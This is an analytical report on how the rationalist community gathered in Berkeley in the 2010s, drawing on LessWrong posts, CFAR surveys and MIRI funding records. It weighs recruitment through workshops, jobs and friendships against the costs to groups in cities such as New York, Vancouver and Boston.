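# The gathering of rationalists in Berkeley and its effect on other local communities

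## The rationalists and how Berkeley became their centre

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who share an interest in reasoning well and, in many cases, a fear that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. It formed around LessWrong, an online forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members live in many countries, and *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026), a twice-yearly listing of gatherings for readers of one rationalist blog, has entries for more than 180 cities. But during the 2010s many of the most active members moved to Berkeley, California, often to work on AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Organisers elsewhere complained that the moves took away the people who kept their groups going. According to *The SF Bay Area*, a page on LessWrong's wiki, members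 have argued since about 2016 over whether moving there is good for the people who go, or for the community as a whole.

### The blogs and the organisations

Yudkowsky first found a wide readership on Overcoming Bias, a blog about cognitive biases that the economist Robin Hanson launched in November 2006. His essays there, known as the Sequences, became the seed material for the forum LessWrong. Within a few years, Han recounts in *Rat Traps*, the forum's top writers had launched their own blogs. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex, later succeeded by Astral Codex Ten, matters most to this report because its readers also hold meetups and overlap heavily with LessWrong's.

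Before any of these blogs existed, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in July 2000 to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The essays on reasoning were partly meant to serve that aim. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky told a mailing list in April 2003 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book on rationality. That plan probably became the Sequences. In 2009 the institute described LessWrong as a key venue for its recruitment.

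The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) came out of the same circle, and MIRI called it a "child organization". CFAR develops techniques for clearer thinking and teaches them at workshops. It took its present name in the spring of 2012. Until then it was called "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org".

Effective altruism is a separate movement with many of the same people. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) describes it as arising alongside rationalism and applying a similar approach to ethics and charity. Members of both were debating the risks of AI long before the subject became mainstream. The overlap mattered later in the decade, when donors close to effective altruism began to fund AI safety on a large scale.

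### New York had the first strong local group

In 2010, New York would have been a reasonable guess for the community's future centre. Yudkowsky had met Overcoming Bias readers there in March 2008, at a Starbucks on Astor Place, after announcing the meetup in *New York OB Meetup (ad-hoc) on Monday, Mar 24, 6pm*, but nothing regular seems to have come of it. The lasting group dates from 24 April 2009, when Hanson, in the city for a conference, organised a meetup. About 15 people came, and one of them, Will Ryan, handed out business cards and set up a mailing list. They called themselves Overcoming Bias NYC, or OBNYC.

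LessWrong Wiki's *NYC meetup group* (2018) describes the early history of OBNYC, the New York group, mostly through two volunteers. Jasen Murray ran the group for its first year. Meeting times and places were haphazard until August 2009, when he committed to being at a fixed spot twice a month for at least two hours. People began to come every time because they knew he would be there. In April 2010, when the group was a year old, he left to run the Visiting Fellows program at the Singularity Institute, an AI organisation on the West Coast.

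The group did better after Ryan took over. It began meeting weekly and moved most meetings from a diner to a private home. Members held strategy sessions on one another's lives, and by the autumn they wanted to meet more than once a week. In March 2011 Ryan published an account of their methods on LessWrong for others to copy. The next day another member posted "Towards a Bay Area Less Wrong Community". The title suggests that the Californians thought they were behind, although Bay Area readers had been holding meetups since at least March 2009. A general guide to running a meetup followed in June 2012. By then the format was fairly settled, with a volunteer who picks a time and place, keeps turning up, and makes newcomers welcome.

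The community's main holiday also began in New York. In December 2011 Raymond Arnold and 19 friends gathered in an apartment there to try out Secular Solstice, a winter evening of songs and speeches that moves from light into darkness and back. Arnold later left for California too. In November 2017, when the wiki's history described his departure as regrettable, OBNYC was drawing between 7 and 15 people a week. The group still lists weekly Tuesday meetups.

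### How MIRI and CFAR came to Berkeley

The Singularity Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, four years before LessWrong existed. The institute's notice, quoted on the LessWrong wiki, names only three people and says that the move should help them "stay in better contact with donors, and cultivate team members and additional collaborators". The notice mentions Silicon Valley, not Berkeley. That August, the institute's executive director, Emerson, signed a message titled *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near* with an address in Palo Alto, across the bay from Berkeley.

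The plan quickly succeeded in attracting donors. The investor Peter Thiel agreed to match up to $100,000 of donations in a drive that began in December 2005, and he continued to fund the institute for about a decade. The first Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of AI, took place at Stanford in May 2006.

The shift to Berkeley came around the winter of 2010–11. The Visiting Fellows program that had hired Murray used a house in Santa Clara, in the South Bay. In *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, a LessWrong reader planning a visit for January 2011 mentioned hearing about a move to Berkeley. Someone replied that the program had temporary arrangements while it looked for somewhere permanent. Neither the question nor the reply explains the choice of Berkeley.

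On 30 January 2013, MIRI announced its new name, which it thought better suited its growing emphasis on technical research (MIRI, 2013). At the end of June, MIRI and CFAR moved from a cramped office on the outskirts of Berkeley to a floor of 2030 Addison Street, downtown, where people interested in either reasoning or AI risk could visit both organisations. The building was half a block from a regional rail station and two blocks from the University of California campus, where MIRI hoped to get to know professors and students in mathematics and logic. It also expected to benefit from sharing rooms and equipment with CFAR and from "interaction between our two communities" (MIRI, 2013).

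Established organisations moved to the Bay Area to be near donors and possible recruits, and each arrival gave the next one a better reason to come. MIRI came from Atlanta, and GiveWell, the charity evaluator that did much to start effective altruism, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. People often attribute Berkeley's position to founder effects instead. *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* does so because several important organisations started in the area and stayed, but a reader objected that of the organisations it listed, only CFAR had begun there.

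### Money and jobs after 2015

The growth is easiest to see in MIRI's finances. Its largest backer in these years was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism whose money comes mostly from the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy made its first grant, of $500,000, in August 2016 "despite our strong reservations about the technical research we reviewed". A favourable outside review of one MIRI paper helped lead to larger grants. Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, about $2.1 million over two years in February 2019, and about $7.7 million over two years in February 2020. The four grants come to roughly $14.1 million. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's total by July 2022 at more than $14.7 million, so nearly all of it had been awarded before the pandemic. MIRI also raised money from smaller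 donors, including $2.5 million from over 300 people in its fundraiser at the end of 2017.

Other employers and funders appeared around it. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (existential risks are those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) announced its first two grants in September 2017, one of them to MIRI, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. LessWrong, which had been in decline, relaunched late that year with a full-time team. In 2018 MIRI and CFAR began joint workshops on AI risk for computer scientists and held eight in the first year.

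The careers charity 80,000 Hours decided in May 2016 to move from Britain to the Bay Area, and it moved back in 2019. According to the wiki, the first move was finished by October 2016, but the charity's annual review, quoted on the same page, says that it did not have visas for all its staff until April 2017.

By the end of the decade, a person could change jobs several times without leaving the area. In *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020), the LessWrong user mingyuan, who worked for MIRI, reported having worked at four rationalist or effective altruist organisations, and said Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong team had worked at a different four. That team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to the EA Forum, and now also runs Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley.

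### How many people lived there

Nobody took a census. The best estimate for the period just before the pandemic is in a footnote to mingyuan's post, and it starts from group houses, which are homes that several members of the community rent together. The author counted about 30 in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco, assumed an average of five residents, and assumed that about half the community lived in such houses:

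- 38 houses × 5 people = 190 people in group houses
- 190 ÷ ½ = 380 people in all

The text of the post rounds this up to "at least 400", because the author thought the method probably gave too low a figure.

The count of houses is fairly reliable because it comes from someone who knew the scene well, but the share of people living in them is a guess. The total would be 570 if only a third of the community lived in group houses, and 285 if two thirds did. The estimate also includes San Francisco. Counting only the Berkeley houses gives 300, the number that Arnold (2019) used in passing for the people "here" in *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission*. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since he and mingyuan moved in the same circles. Arnold also remembered a friend in 2015 speaking of "a couple hundred people", so the community had apparently grown by about half in four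 years.

As a cross-check, Mingyuan noted that the 2019 winter Solstice sold nearly 300 tickets. If the buyers all came from the 380 residents, almost four in five residents bought one, which is a lot even for the biggest event of the year. Some buyers were presumably visitors or friends from outside the community. But the hall also limited sales. Arnold's *Bay Winter Solstice seating-scarcity* (2020) explained that the planetarium seated 240, with an overflow room, and that the event had sold out for several years. Arnold did not find that many people had been shut out, though. About ten told him they would have come or brought others if seats had seemed less scarce, while 20 who had said they were coming stayed away. The ticket sales therefore make a community of 150 or 200 hard to believe, but they can't be used to distinguish between 400 and 600. About 400 for the Bay Area, with most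 of them in or near Berkeley, seems reasonable as a rough estimate.

Royster reported in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* that nearly 500 people attended the Berkeley Secular Solstice on 6 December 2025. The theatre had 490 seats, so capacity may again have limited attendance, and some of the audience had flown in from Paris and Berlin. Still, the gathering was more than 50% larger than in 2019, and the guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

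### Five views of the move

Observers disagree about the gathering in Berkeley. Some think the community needs one centre and should keep the one it has. In 2020 mingyuan, despite disliking life in the Bay Area more than most, recommended staying there as the surest way to preserve the in-person community, with Boston or Oxford as the alternative if it had to leave. Others point to the harm to communities elsewhere. In *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, Gaensbauer (2018) argued that Seattle had probably lost more members to Berkeley than any other city, and that some smaller groups had collapsed. Critics also say that Berkeley drew energetic newcomers away from the aims that had brought them there. Some accept the case for a single centre but would put it somewhere cheaper, which Arnold thought impossible for a community of 300 with ties to Silicon Valley donors. Others would prefer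 several centres, each big enough to offer work and company, so that people could take part without moving to California.

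## How people were recruited to Berkeley in the 2010s

People came to Berkeley after CFAR workshops, for jobs at AI safety organisations, for funding they thought they couldn't get elsewhere, and because friends who had already moved invited them. Moving also raised their standing among other rationalists. Organisers in other cities often described all this as a recruitment campaign, which, if true, would mean that someone could have called it off.

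### CFAR workshops

The only useful numbers come from CFAR, which surveyed its alumni on whether its workshops had led them to do more good. By June 2017, CFAR had 894 alumni and credited 159 of them with an "increase in expected impact" (CFAR 2017). To qualify, a person had to be on a promising path, much better than their old one, and CFAR had to have played a significant part in the change. Of the 159, 29% said they had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of the other respondents.

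CFAR did not give the total number of movers, but the percentages allow an estimate. Roughly half the alumni answered, or about 450 people:

- 159 people × 29% = about 46 movers
- 290 people × 7% = about 20 movers

That makes about 66. If the alumni who did not answer moved at the lower rate, the total is nearly 100. The Bay Area community had perhaps 400 people in 2019. Some of the movers had presumably left by then, and some would have come without CFAR. All 12 AI safety workers CFAR profiled knew about the field before their first workshop, and eight had already made it a major focus. Still, workshops seem to have helped bring a good share of the community to the area.

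The gap between 29% and 7% is weaker evidence that moving made people more effective. CFAR warned that enthusiastic people might be more likely both to move and to have an impact. The definition also accounts for some of the gap. Of the 159 people, 15 qualified mainly through work with MIRI and another 13 through work with CFAR or related summer programmes, and many of those jobs were in Berkeley.

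People rarely moved straight after their first workshop, judging by the cases in another CFAR report, *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (2017). Stephanie Zolayvar was a software engineer at Google in Seattle who donated part of her salary to charity. She attended a workshop in September 2014, trained as a mentor, and then volunteered at several more workshops. There she got to know people who worked full-time on the kinds of problems her donations were meant to address, and she began to think she could do the same. In mid-2015 she left Google and moved to the Bay Area to look for such work. Living near her new friends was an added attraction. Her best guess was that she would still have been in Seattle without CFAR.

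*Something about Status Ladders in Berkeley* describes a similar history. Its anonymous author attended one workshop as a participant, volunteered at two, and spent about two months around the MIRI and CFAR office in early 2017. CFAR's survey also suggests that repeated contact mattered. Of the 159, 35% had volunteered or attended an alumni workshop since April 2015, compared with 7% of the other respondents.

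### Why visitors went home dissatisfied

Evan Gaensbauer, the Vancouver organiser who wrote *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*, had friends who attended an early CFAR workshop and lived in the Bay Area for several months in 2013. They came home with many stories and persuaded him and several others to attend workshops too. Each of them returned excited and then became depressed. Gaensbauer tried to get his friends to build something similar in Vancouver, but most of them had concluded that it was possible only in Berkeley.

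A workshop gives people a few days of intense conversation with strangers who quickly feel like close friends. Afterward, the ordinary meetup at home seems dull. Much of this difference came from the workshop, but the Vancouver visitors attributed it to Berkeley.

In the comments, a Berkeley resident called stardust, who ran a community space there, wrote that the same slump followed workshops in Berkeley and that the thriving community Gaensbauer imagined did not exist outside them. Another commenter thought that every good workshop or summer camp had this effect and that nobody knew how to prevent it. Gaensbauer largely agreed. He noted that many outsiders visited only for workshops, alumni reunions and big conferences, so they saw Berkeley at its most exciting and described it that way when they got home. A description of a Bay Area Solstice, quoted on LessWrong's wiki, gives some independent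 support for stardust's account. The Solstice's theme was that people kept arriving on "a promise of community" and finding that everyone wanted time with the same few well-connected residents.

The reply explains the slump well. But it did little to help Vancouver, because people who expect living in Berkeley to be like attending a workshop will still want to move there.

*Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* describes a similar case on the East Coast. Its author, who now runs a yearly rationalist gathering in New York, first attended it as a participant and found it life-changing. Most of the people the author had enjoyed meeting there lived in Boston, so the author began visiting Boston and moved there in November 2019. Intense events apparently draw people towards wherever the other guests live. CFAR's usual venue, its staff and many of its volunteers were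 in the Bay Area.

Workshops could also strengthen the groups that people went home to. Boston already had monthly LessWrong meetups in 2010, and CFAR reports that the group became much more active after many members attended workshops between 2011 and 2013. In 2013 several of them rented a house together, modeled on group houses they had seen in California and New York, and called it Citadel. Its residents helped launch the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, in 2014. A New York member who attended a CFAR workshop for mentors in March 2018 came home determined to improve the Tuesday meetups, and within about two months the group had met several new people and found a second venue.

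CFAR chose the Boston story to show its success, and Gaensbauer chose the Vancouver story to explain a problem, so neither is a fair sample. But CFAR's survey gives some reason to think Boston was not a rare exception. Of the 159 alumni, 17 qualified mainly by leading or helping to run local groups and events, slightly more than the 15 who qualified through MIRI. Perhaps Boston did better than Vancouver because its returning members came back to a stronger group.

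### Jobs and the hope of jobs

MIRI sometimes used CFAR's programmes to recruit researchers it already knew. Benya Fallenstein had collaborated with MIRI while attending the University of Vienna, and MIRI had discussed hiring her full-time, but she felt unable to leave her PhD. Shortly after a workshop in July 2013, a conversation with a CFAR staff member helped her work out why leaving felt so bad. She decided the problems were fixable and made plans to join MIRI. She then asked about Nate Soares, whom MIRI took on in 2014 and who became its executive director the next year. Soares thought it would have taken him at least two more years to get involved without her.

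Scott Garrabrant was a graduate student in mathematics in Los Angeles when he attended the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week course for prospective AI safety researchers that CFAR ran and MIRI paid for. He had expected to spend another year on his PhD, but he finished it in five months and joined MIRI in December. He guessed that without the course he would most likely have joined about half a year later. According to CFAR's case studies, the programmes often sped up a move that was already likely.

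Jobs at MIRI can account directly for very few of the people who came, since it had only six research fellows in January 2017. The hope of a job probably drew more. Zolayvar moved before she had found one, and CFAR counted 28 alumni who were preparing for careers in technical AI safety but did not yet have a job in the field. Moving to the Bay Area was also fairly safe for programmers, because they could work in the technology industry if they found no job in AI safety. A commenter on mingyuan's 2020 post, *The Rationalist Community's Location Problem*, argued that MIRI would find it easier to persuade a top programmer to move to the Bay Area, with a salary to match its house prices, than to Montevideo or Phoenix.

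### The belief that money went only to the Bay Area

According to Gaensbauer, many rationalists elsewhere thought that donors supported only Bay Area projects and that it was futile to start anything where they lived. One commenter on his post accused Bay Area funders of deliberately using this belief. The commenter said funders told people that anyone serious would live there, and people moved because they could not risk looking unserious. Another commenter thought funders were not coercing anyone, but preferred nearby projects because working with distant partners is a little more trouble. Funders may also take a refusal to move as a weak sign that someone lacks commitment, this commenter added.

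Taken literally, the belief was false. After the Future of Life Institute's conference in January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research and Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. The institute, which Boston volunteers had helped to start, administered the money. In May 2017 Open Philanthropy granted CFAR $340,000 for a summer programme in Europe, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. A Berkeley address was also not enough to get funding. The Centre for Effective Altruism, another funder, turned down stardust's community space in favour of groups with longer track records.

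These cases do not show that an unknown organiser in another city could have raised money for a rationality project. The European grant still went through a Berkeley organisation, and Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* (2018) lists a further $1 million in general support for CFAR in January 2018. Established organisations got most of the money the sources mention, and the established organisation in rationality training was in Berkeley.

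### Friends and standing

In the summer of 2012 Shannon Friedman, a counsellor in Berkeley, offered her spare room for a few days to women from LessWrong. *Berkeley visit report* describes the stay of one woman who accepted, the organiser of the LessWrong group in Fort Collins, Colorado. Over four days in Berkeley and San Francisco she met Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's executive director Luke Muehlhauser, and Julia Galef of CFAR, who had herself come from New York. She also went to a housewarming party. Nothing in the report suggests that Friedman urged her guest to move. But the guest had spent four days in company she could hardly have found at home, and she published her enthusiastic account on LessWrong.

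People who moved could recruit from the groups they had left. One New York commenter described someone who left New York for a job in San Francisco and then recruited more New Yorkers.

Those who went also gained standing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a New York blogger, complained in *What Is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture* (2017) that people who moved there used "rationalist community" to mean the rationalists in Berkeley, and saw other groups as a source of recruits. He quoted Raymond Arnold, who was driving across the country to live in Berkeley. Arnold described a "palpable buzz" on his visits, a feeling that trying to save the world was perfectly normal.

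Gaensbauer wrote that rationalists often used "leveling up" to mean becoming good enough to work at an existential risk organisation or on another important project in Berkeley. A disheartened member of another group, quoted in the comments, expected newcomers to leave "if they actually develop agency", by which the community meant the ability to act on one's own plans. By that reasoning, people who stayed seemed to lack agency. Readers outside Berkeley also worried about missing the best discussions. One person quoted on LessWrong's wiki thought the ideas people exchanged in person, for example at CFAR workshops, were far ahead of anything in print.

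### Was there a campaign?

Gaensbauer quoted a commenter who called recruitment to Berkeley "very aggressive" and had sometimes felt that Berkeley people would not waste time on anyone who refused to move. Gaensbauer said that people in Vancouver had felt much the same. Mowshowitz wrote in May 2018 that people kept trying to recruit him and his wife, most recently the day before, although he had published many articles objecting to it.

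Others in the same discussion had a milder experience. The New Yorker who had returned from the mentors' workshop pointed out that several of his best friends, including his wife, had moved to New York from the Bay Area. Another commenter disliked talk of "raiding" because people who move make their own decisions. That objection is partly fair, but Mowshowitz had also made his own decision, and people kept asking him to change it.

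Gaensbauer accepted the complaints but thought nobody had planned the gathering. He argued that the Berkeley community was not a single agent and that it was pointless to act as though someone at its center was plotting against other cities.

The public appeals from these years support him. In July 2017 Scott Alexander, who was about to move to California, used his blog to advertise a three-bedroom house on Ward Street in Berkeley for $4,100 a month. He said residents were trying to get as many rationalists as possible to live near one another. Later that month Katja Grace published a blog post titled "Be my neighbor". In February 2018 mingyuan went further in a guide for meetup organisers. In a passage on sending people to the Bay, mingyuan called moving there one of the best things a person could do about existential risk, but admitted that the subject was controversial. The guide included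 a disclaimer that the opinions were mingyuan's own and not any employer's, and mingyuan later changed "the Bay" to "a major hub".

The record from 2015 to 2019 shows many efforts like these, all of them separate. No organisation announced a plan to bring the rationalist community to Berkeley. A private understanding is harder to rule out, because much of the discussion took place on Facebook or in conversation.

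CFAR and MIRI came closest to running the campaign that critics had in mind. In 2016 CFAR decided to focus especially on what its alumni did about AI risk, and its joint programmes with MIRI were plainly meant to find and train researchers. But neither organisation needed everyone else to come, and some of what CFAR did would have been odd if it were trying to gather people in one city. It held two of its three introductory workshops in the last quarter of 2017 in Prague, with help from local organisers, according to its year-end letter to alumni (CFAR 2017). It also counted running a local group as a way to have an impact. CFAR and MIRI deliberately recruited people into AI safety, and many of them ended up in Berkeley because MIRI was there.

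Some people considered moving without being recruited. *Exploratory Visit to the Bay Area* is about a five-day scouting trip that a LessWrong reader in Boston organised for himself because he thought people in technology should live at the centre of their industry. He guessed that many other readers were considering a move and invited them along. One commenter suggested that he skip the Berkeley meetups for those in the South Bay, and another advised him to stay in Boston if he had more friends and roots there. Afterwards he put a dollar value on factors ranging from the weather to the rent. San Francisco came out only $1,000 a year ahead of Boston, and he did not consider that a strong reason to move.

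Mowshowitz could have had this experience without any campaign to recruit him. If someone has 50 friends in Berkeley and each raises the subject twice a year, they will hear about it roughly twice a week. Each friend may think of it as an occasional friendly suggestion, but the person hearing them all has good reason to feel hounded and nobody to complain to about the total.

### Visas and cheaper universities

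Moving to Berkeley was harder from outside the United States. Gaensbauer thought Vancouver had lost fewer people than American cities mainly because permanent residence was hard to get. Someone without a degree or skills that large companies wanted might have little chance of a visa, and would also have to find health insurance. The process was slow even for 80,000 Hours, which had money and staff, when it moved from Britain.

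University costs had a more indirect effect. Many countries subsidise undergraduate and graduate study more heavily than the United States does, so students had a reason to stay in their home countries until their mid or late twenties. Gaensbauer observed that by then, many of the rationalists he knew had settled and no longer wanted to leave. He thought this made groups abroad more stable. One commenter on his post suggested using this as a selling point, since a Canadian who wants to live in Vancouver can simply do so.

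These are one organiser's impressions, and CFAR's published figures do not separate movers by nationality. They are plausible, but visas were far from a complete barrier. Fallenstein came from Vienna, and a cohort of leading members left Melbourne for the Bay Area. Visas were probably least of an obstacle for people with scarce technical skills or an employer willing to sponsor them, the same people AI safety organisations most wanted to hire.

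One of Gaensbauer's friends in Vancouver later recalled a time when everyone there was depressed because it was too difficult for them all to move to the Bay Area.

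## The case for gathering in one place

According to *One hub, or many?* (2020), a question a reader posted on LessWrong, the guiding idea for years was that good things would happen if enough good people and organisations were close together in the Bay Area. The reader did not know whether the results had been good or bad overall.

Claire Wang, who posts as mingyuan, made the fullest case for the idea a month later in *Location Discussion Takeaways*. The pandemic had emptied most of the Berkeley group houses she knew, MIRI was thinking about leaving California, and she had spent six weeks collecting other people's suggestions for where to go. In her view, the community existed to carry out "the project of rationality", so she wanted a place where members could work on it productively. She thought that depended mainly on a thriving in-person community and a sense of safety.

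This is an argument for having a hub, a city with enough members and organisations that other people move there to join them. It is a much weaker argument for choosing Berkeley, and mingyuan wrote that she would probably have chosen Oxford if she could have moved everyone by magic.

Scott Alexander made a similar argument in the comments on *The Rationalist Community’s Location Problem*. He favoured the Bay Area because he thought it was better for spreading ideas and achieving things, though he had no doubt that rationalists should live somewhere else if the aim were to make existing rationalists happy.

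Some of the arguments that he, mingyuan and others gave would work for any city with enough rationalists, while others would work only if nearly all rationalists lived in the same city.

### Changing jobs without moving house

Mingyuan thought that she and Habryka had been able to change jobs as often as they had only because so many community members lived in the area. People who change employers within the area keep their homes and friends, and they take what they have learned to the next organisation. Failed projects also do less damage, because the staff can find related work nearby.

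Vaniver, a LessWrong moderator who had come to the Bay Area to work for MIRI, was less convinced. He replied that if MIRI had been in Oxford all along, people might still have moved between organisations but changed cities when they did, and many more of them would have lived in Boston and Seattle. That would have spread experienced people more widely, but some would have turned down good jobs because of a partner's career or a child's schooling.

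Being able to change jobs without moving is a good reason to want a city with several suitable employers, but a second city besides Berkeley could have them too. Oxford and London, an hour apart by train, were together one candidate in 2020. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research centre, and London had 80,000 Hours.

### Chance meetings

One commenter on mingyuan's first post thought that "chance meetings among extraverts" had done a lot to shape the history of cultures and organisations. The commenter also thought hubs would have to become much worse before leaving them made sense, except for people who wanted to raise children.

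Another commenter in the thread lived in a group house whose residents had arranged the rooms so that people would keep running into one another. The commenter explained that people have fewer conversations when they need an appointment for each one, and that unexpected introductions disappear first because people make appointments only with those they already know about. A third commenter, who rarely approached strangers, had met people through parties and mutual friends and had found work at organisations that probably wouldn't have been open to them elsewhere.

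One reader doubted that this required a whole hub. The reader argued that people probably get a large part of the value of company from the two people they see most, and a good deal more from the next five, so a single house of rationalists might be enough. The reply was that the gains come over years, as more organisations form and newcomers find mentors and jobs, although even the Bay Area did not have enough of either for everyone. The reader largely accepted this, writing that networking could happen online in principle but mostly doesn't in practice. Mingyuan also pointed to a review of research on distributed teams.

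Some arithmetic shows what a split might cost. If any two people might start something together, the number of possible pairs among 400 people is:

- one hub of 400: 400 × 399 ÷ 2 = 79,800 pairs
- two hubs of 200: 2 × (200 × 199 ÷ 2) = 39,800 pairs

Chance meetings give a single hub some advantage, but probably a much smaller one than the number of possible partnerships implies. Splitting the group between two cities halves that number, but nobody gets to know 399 people well. Someone with time for 100 acquaintances could find them in either city and would only have fewer people to choose from.

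The benefits of gathering depend on people living very close together. According to *PSA*, a LessWrong post by a former San Francisco resident, San Francisco lost its rationalists to Berkeley and Oakland as other cities did, but more easily because the move was shorter. A critic of the single hub observed that crossing the Bay Area could take as long as flying between European cities. People who moved to the region for chance meetings but settled in the wrong part of it may have had few.

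Visitors can have chance meetings too. In *Bits and bricks*, a 2025 podcast interview with Habryka, Patrick McKenzie credited Lighthaven's irregular layout with making people at conferences bump into one another between talks. Habryka thought a good conference should be designed around such encounters, which at most venues happen in the corridors. A weekend conference can introduce people who live thousands of miles apart, but it is less useful for the many further conversations that two people who like each other's ideas need before they start anything.

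### How LessWrong came back

Mingyuan's main example of a chance meeting was the revival of LessWrong. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, the site declined steadily in 2015 and 2016, some people then declared it dead, and a team led by Habryka took over in 2017. Habryka told mingyuan that he would very probably not have started the new version if he had not known Vaniver socially. Habryka had moved to the Bay Area because MIRI and CFAR were there, and mingyuan believed that Vaniver had too. She thought there were probably other such stories, but this was the only one she felt confident telling.

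Vaniver answered that he had laid the groundwork for the revival while living in Austin, Texas, and he suspected that distance had helped. If he had lived in Berkeley, he might have thought the site's decline was a pity and kept going to parties, but in Austin he still cared strongly about the site. Meeting people in person had mattered, but he had done that by flying to CFAR alumni reunions and Solstices.

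The two accounts are about different stages of the project. First, someone needed the authority to change the site. Users discussed on LessWrong whether to give Vaniver sole control, which didn't require anyone to be in California. Someone also had to make a public case for saving the site. *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, posted there in 2016, said that arguments can't build on one another unless there is one place where people reliably read and answer them.

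The project then needed someone willing to do the work. Vaniver had moved to the Bay Area in October 2016 to take a job at MIRI. He remembered that Habryka settled on the project a few months later, at a New Year's party held by 80,000 Hours. Habryka recalled learning only when they talked that Vaniver was in charge of the site and had no plans of his own for it. This part of the story supports mingyuan, because Habryka could hardly have written to Vaniver to ask for a job he didn't know Vaniver could give him.

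Finally, they had to win over the people with a stake in the site. Vaniver thought that living in the same city had made this much easier, but he was not sure video calls would have failed. Their meetings with Yudkowsky, for instance, had mostly been scheduled. Habryka later told McKenzie in an interview that he had asked Yudkowsky and a few moderators for permission to try.

The Bay Area probably deserves credit for bringing a programmer and a moderator together at the right time. This supports the argument from chance meetings, but it is only one case, and people tend to remember the parties that had notable results. Smaller communities have similar stories, such as the one about the Boston group house and the Future of Life Institute.

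The project also made it easier to take part from a distance. However, *LessWrong 2.0*, an earlier post about the site's future, pointed out that people can organise a meetup on LessWrong but can't attend one there.

### Hiring and newcomers

Alexander made three points about recruitment. He said that MIRI might attract a top programmer to the Bay Area, but not to Montevideo or Phoenix. He also thought that the chance to socialise with Berkeley and Stanford professors would help the Centre for Effective Altruism interest people in its ideas. Finally, he argued that someone who occasionally read LessWrong, and might become more involved, was more likely to live in the Bay Area than anywhere else the community could go.

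Mingyuan added that talented people kept arriving in the area for technology jobs or to study at the University of California, so organisations did not have to persuade every recruit to move. Other commenters brought up dating. One said that an employer in a remote place may be able to hire only married people, because single people want to live where they can meet someone.

These are good reasons to put an AI safety organisation in a large technology or university city, but weaker reasons to put every organisation in the same one. Another commenter said Seattle was probably the second-best American city for hiring programmers. Alexander's occasional readers may well be more likely to live in the Bay Area than in any other city, but most of them could still live elsewhere.

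The makeup of LessWrong's own team suggests that the talent pool was never mainly local. Vaniver counted two Americans among its six core members, and the rest had come from various countries on visas. He wasn't sure whether this meant that good people can usually get into the United States, or that even more of them would have gathered in Oxford if MIRI had been there. He generally thought that gathering in one place helps people get work done, while recruitment benefits from a healthy group near every major university and technology centre.

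One commenter rejected the goal of drawing occasional readers into the community. The commenter hoped these readers would understand the ideas and use them wherever they lived, and thought that reorganising one's life around a community required far more justifying evidence than reading a blog.

### Leaving an employer

A hub can also make it easier to quit a job. Adam Scholl, whom mingyuan quoted, argued that the Bay Area's many well-paid jobs, especially for programmers, gave people "more lines of retreat" than they would have elsewhere. They could find new work without having to move and make new friends. Mingyuan worried that if MIRI went to a rural area with nothing else for rationalists, only very committed people would go, and they might be afraid to leave.

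People need to be able to leave the community as well as an employer. Another commenter pointed out that in a large city, people can gradually notice that a group doesn't suit them and drift into another. If rationalists took over a small town, anyone who tired of them would have to move away.

This is a strong argument against moving to the countryside, but the Bay Area offers this freedom to some people more than others. A commenter on the first location post estimated from a survey that about half of LessWrong's community worked in software. The other half could probably earn about as much in cheaper places. In the comments on *Location Discussion Takeaways*, a Berkeley resident who did not write code and felt too old for student life said that the city seemed more all-or-nothing than most places, and that its politics left them comfortable only around other rationalists. Someone else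 had found good alternatives in the university, start-up founders and programmers, but had not explored any of them very far.

A varied job market and plenty of people outside the community make retreat possible, and many big cities have both. Gathering all the rationalists in one of these cities could even make some departures harder. If nearly every suitable employer is in Berkeley and the staff share houses and friends, a person who leaves one organisation on bad terms may find it awkward to apply to the next. A second hub would give that person somewhere to go.

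### AI companies, donors and universities

The other arguments could apply to Boston or London with small changes, but the argument for being close to the people developing AI applies much more specifically to the Bay Area. One commenter "hated" to say that the hub should stay, but saw no way round it because several organisations were fixed there, such as OpenAI, MIRI and two research groups at the University of California, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research. Some of these could join a coordinated move, but others had ties to larger institutions that could not.

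Another commenter considered closeness to power and ambition an almost overwhelming reason to live near San Francisco. While living elsewhere, this person had tracked where interesting people and projects were, and found a remarkable number near San Francisco. Even a commenter who thought the community was too concentrated in one hub called it a "huge advantage" to be near the place doing the most to shape the future.

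I find this hard to dismiss as a reason for some people to live in the Bay Area.

Being near AI companies is a weaker reason for all rationalists to gather in Berkeley than for AI researchers to do so. A researcher who works with an AI company's staff gains from living near them, while someone who hosts meetups or writes for LessWrong gains much less. Alexander expected this reply and thought that separating people who wanted a pleasant life from those doing important work might do more harm than good, though he did not explain why. Closeness to AI companies may also affect people's judgement of them.

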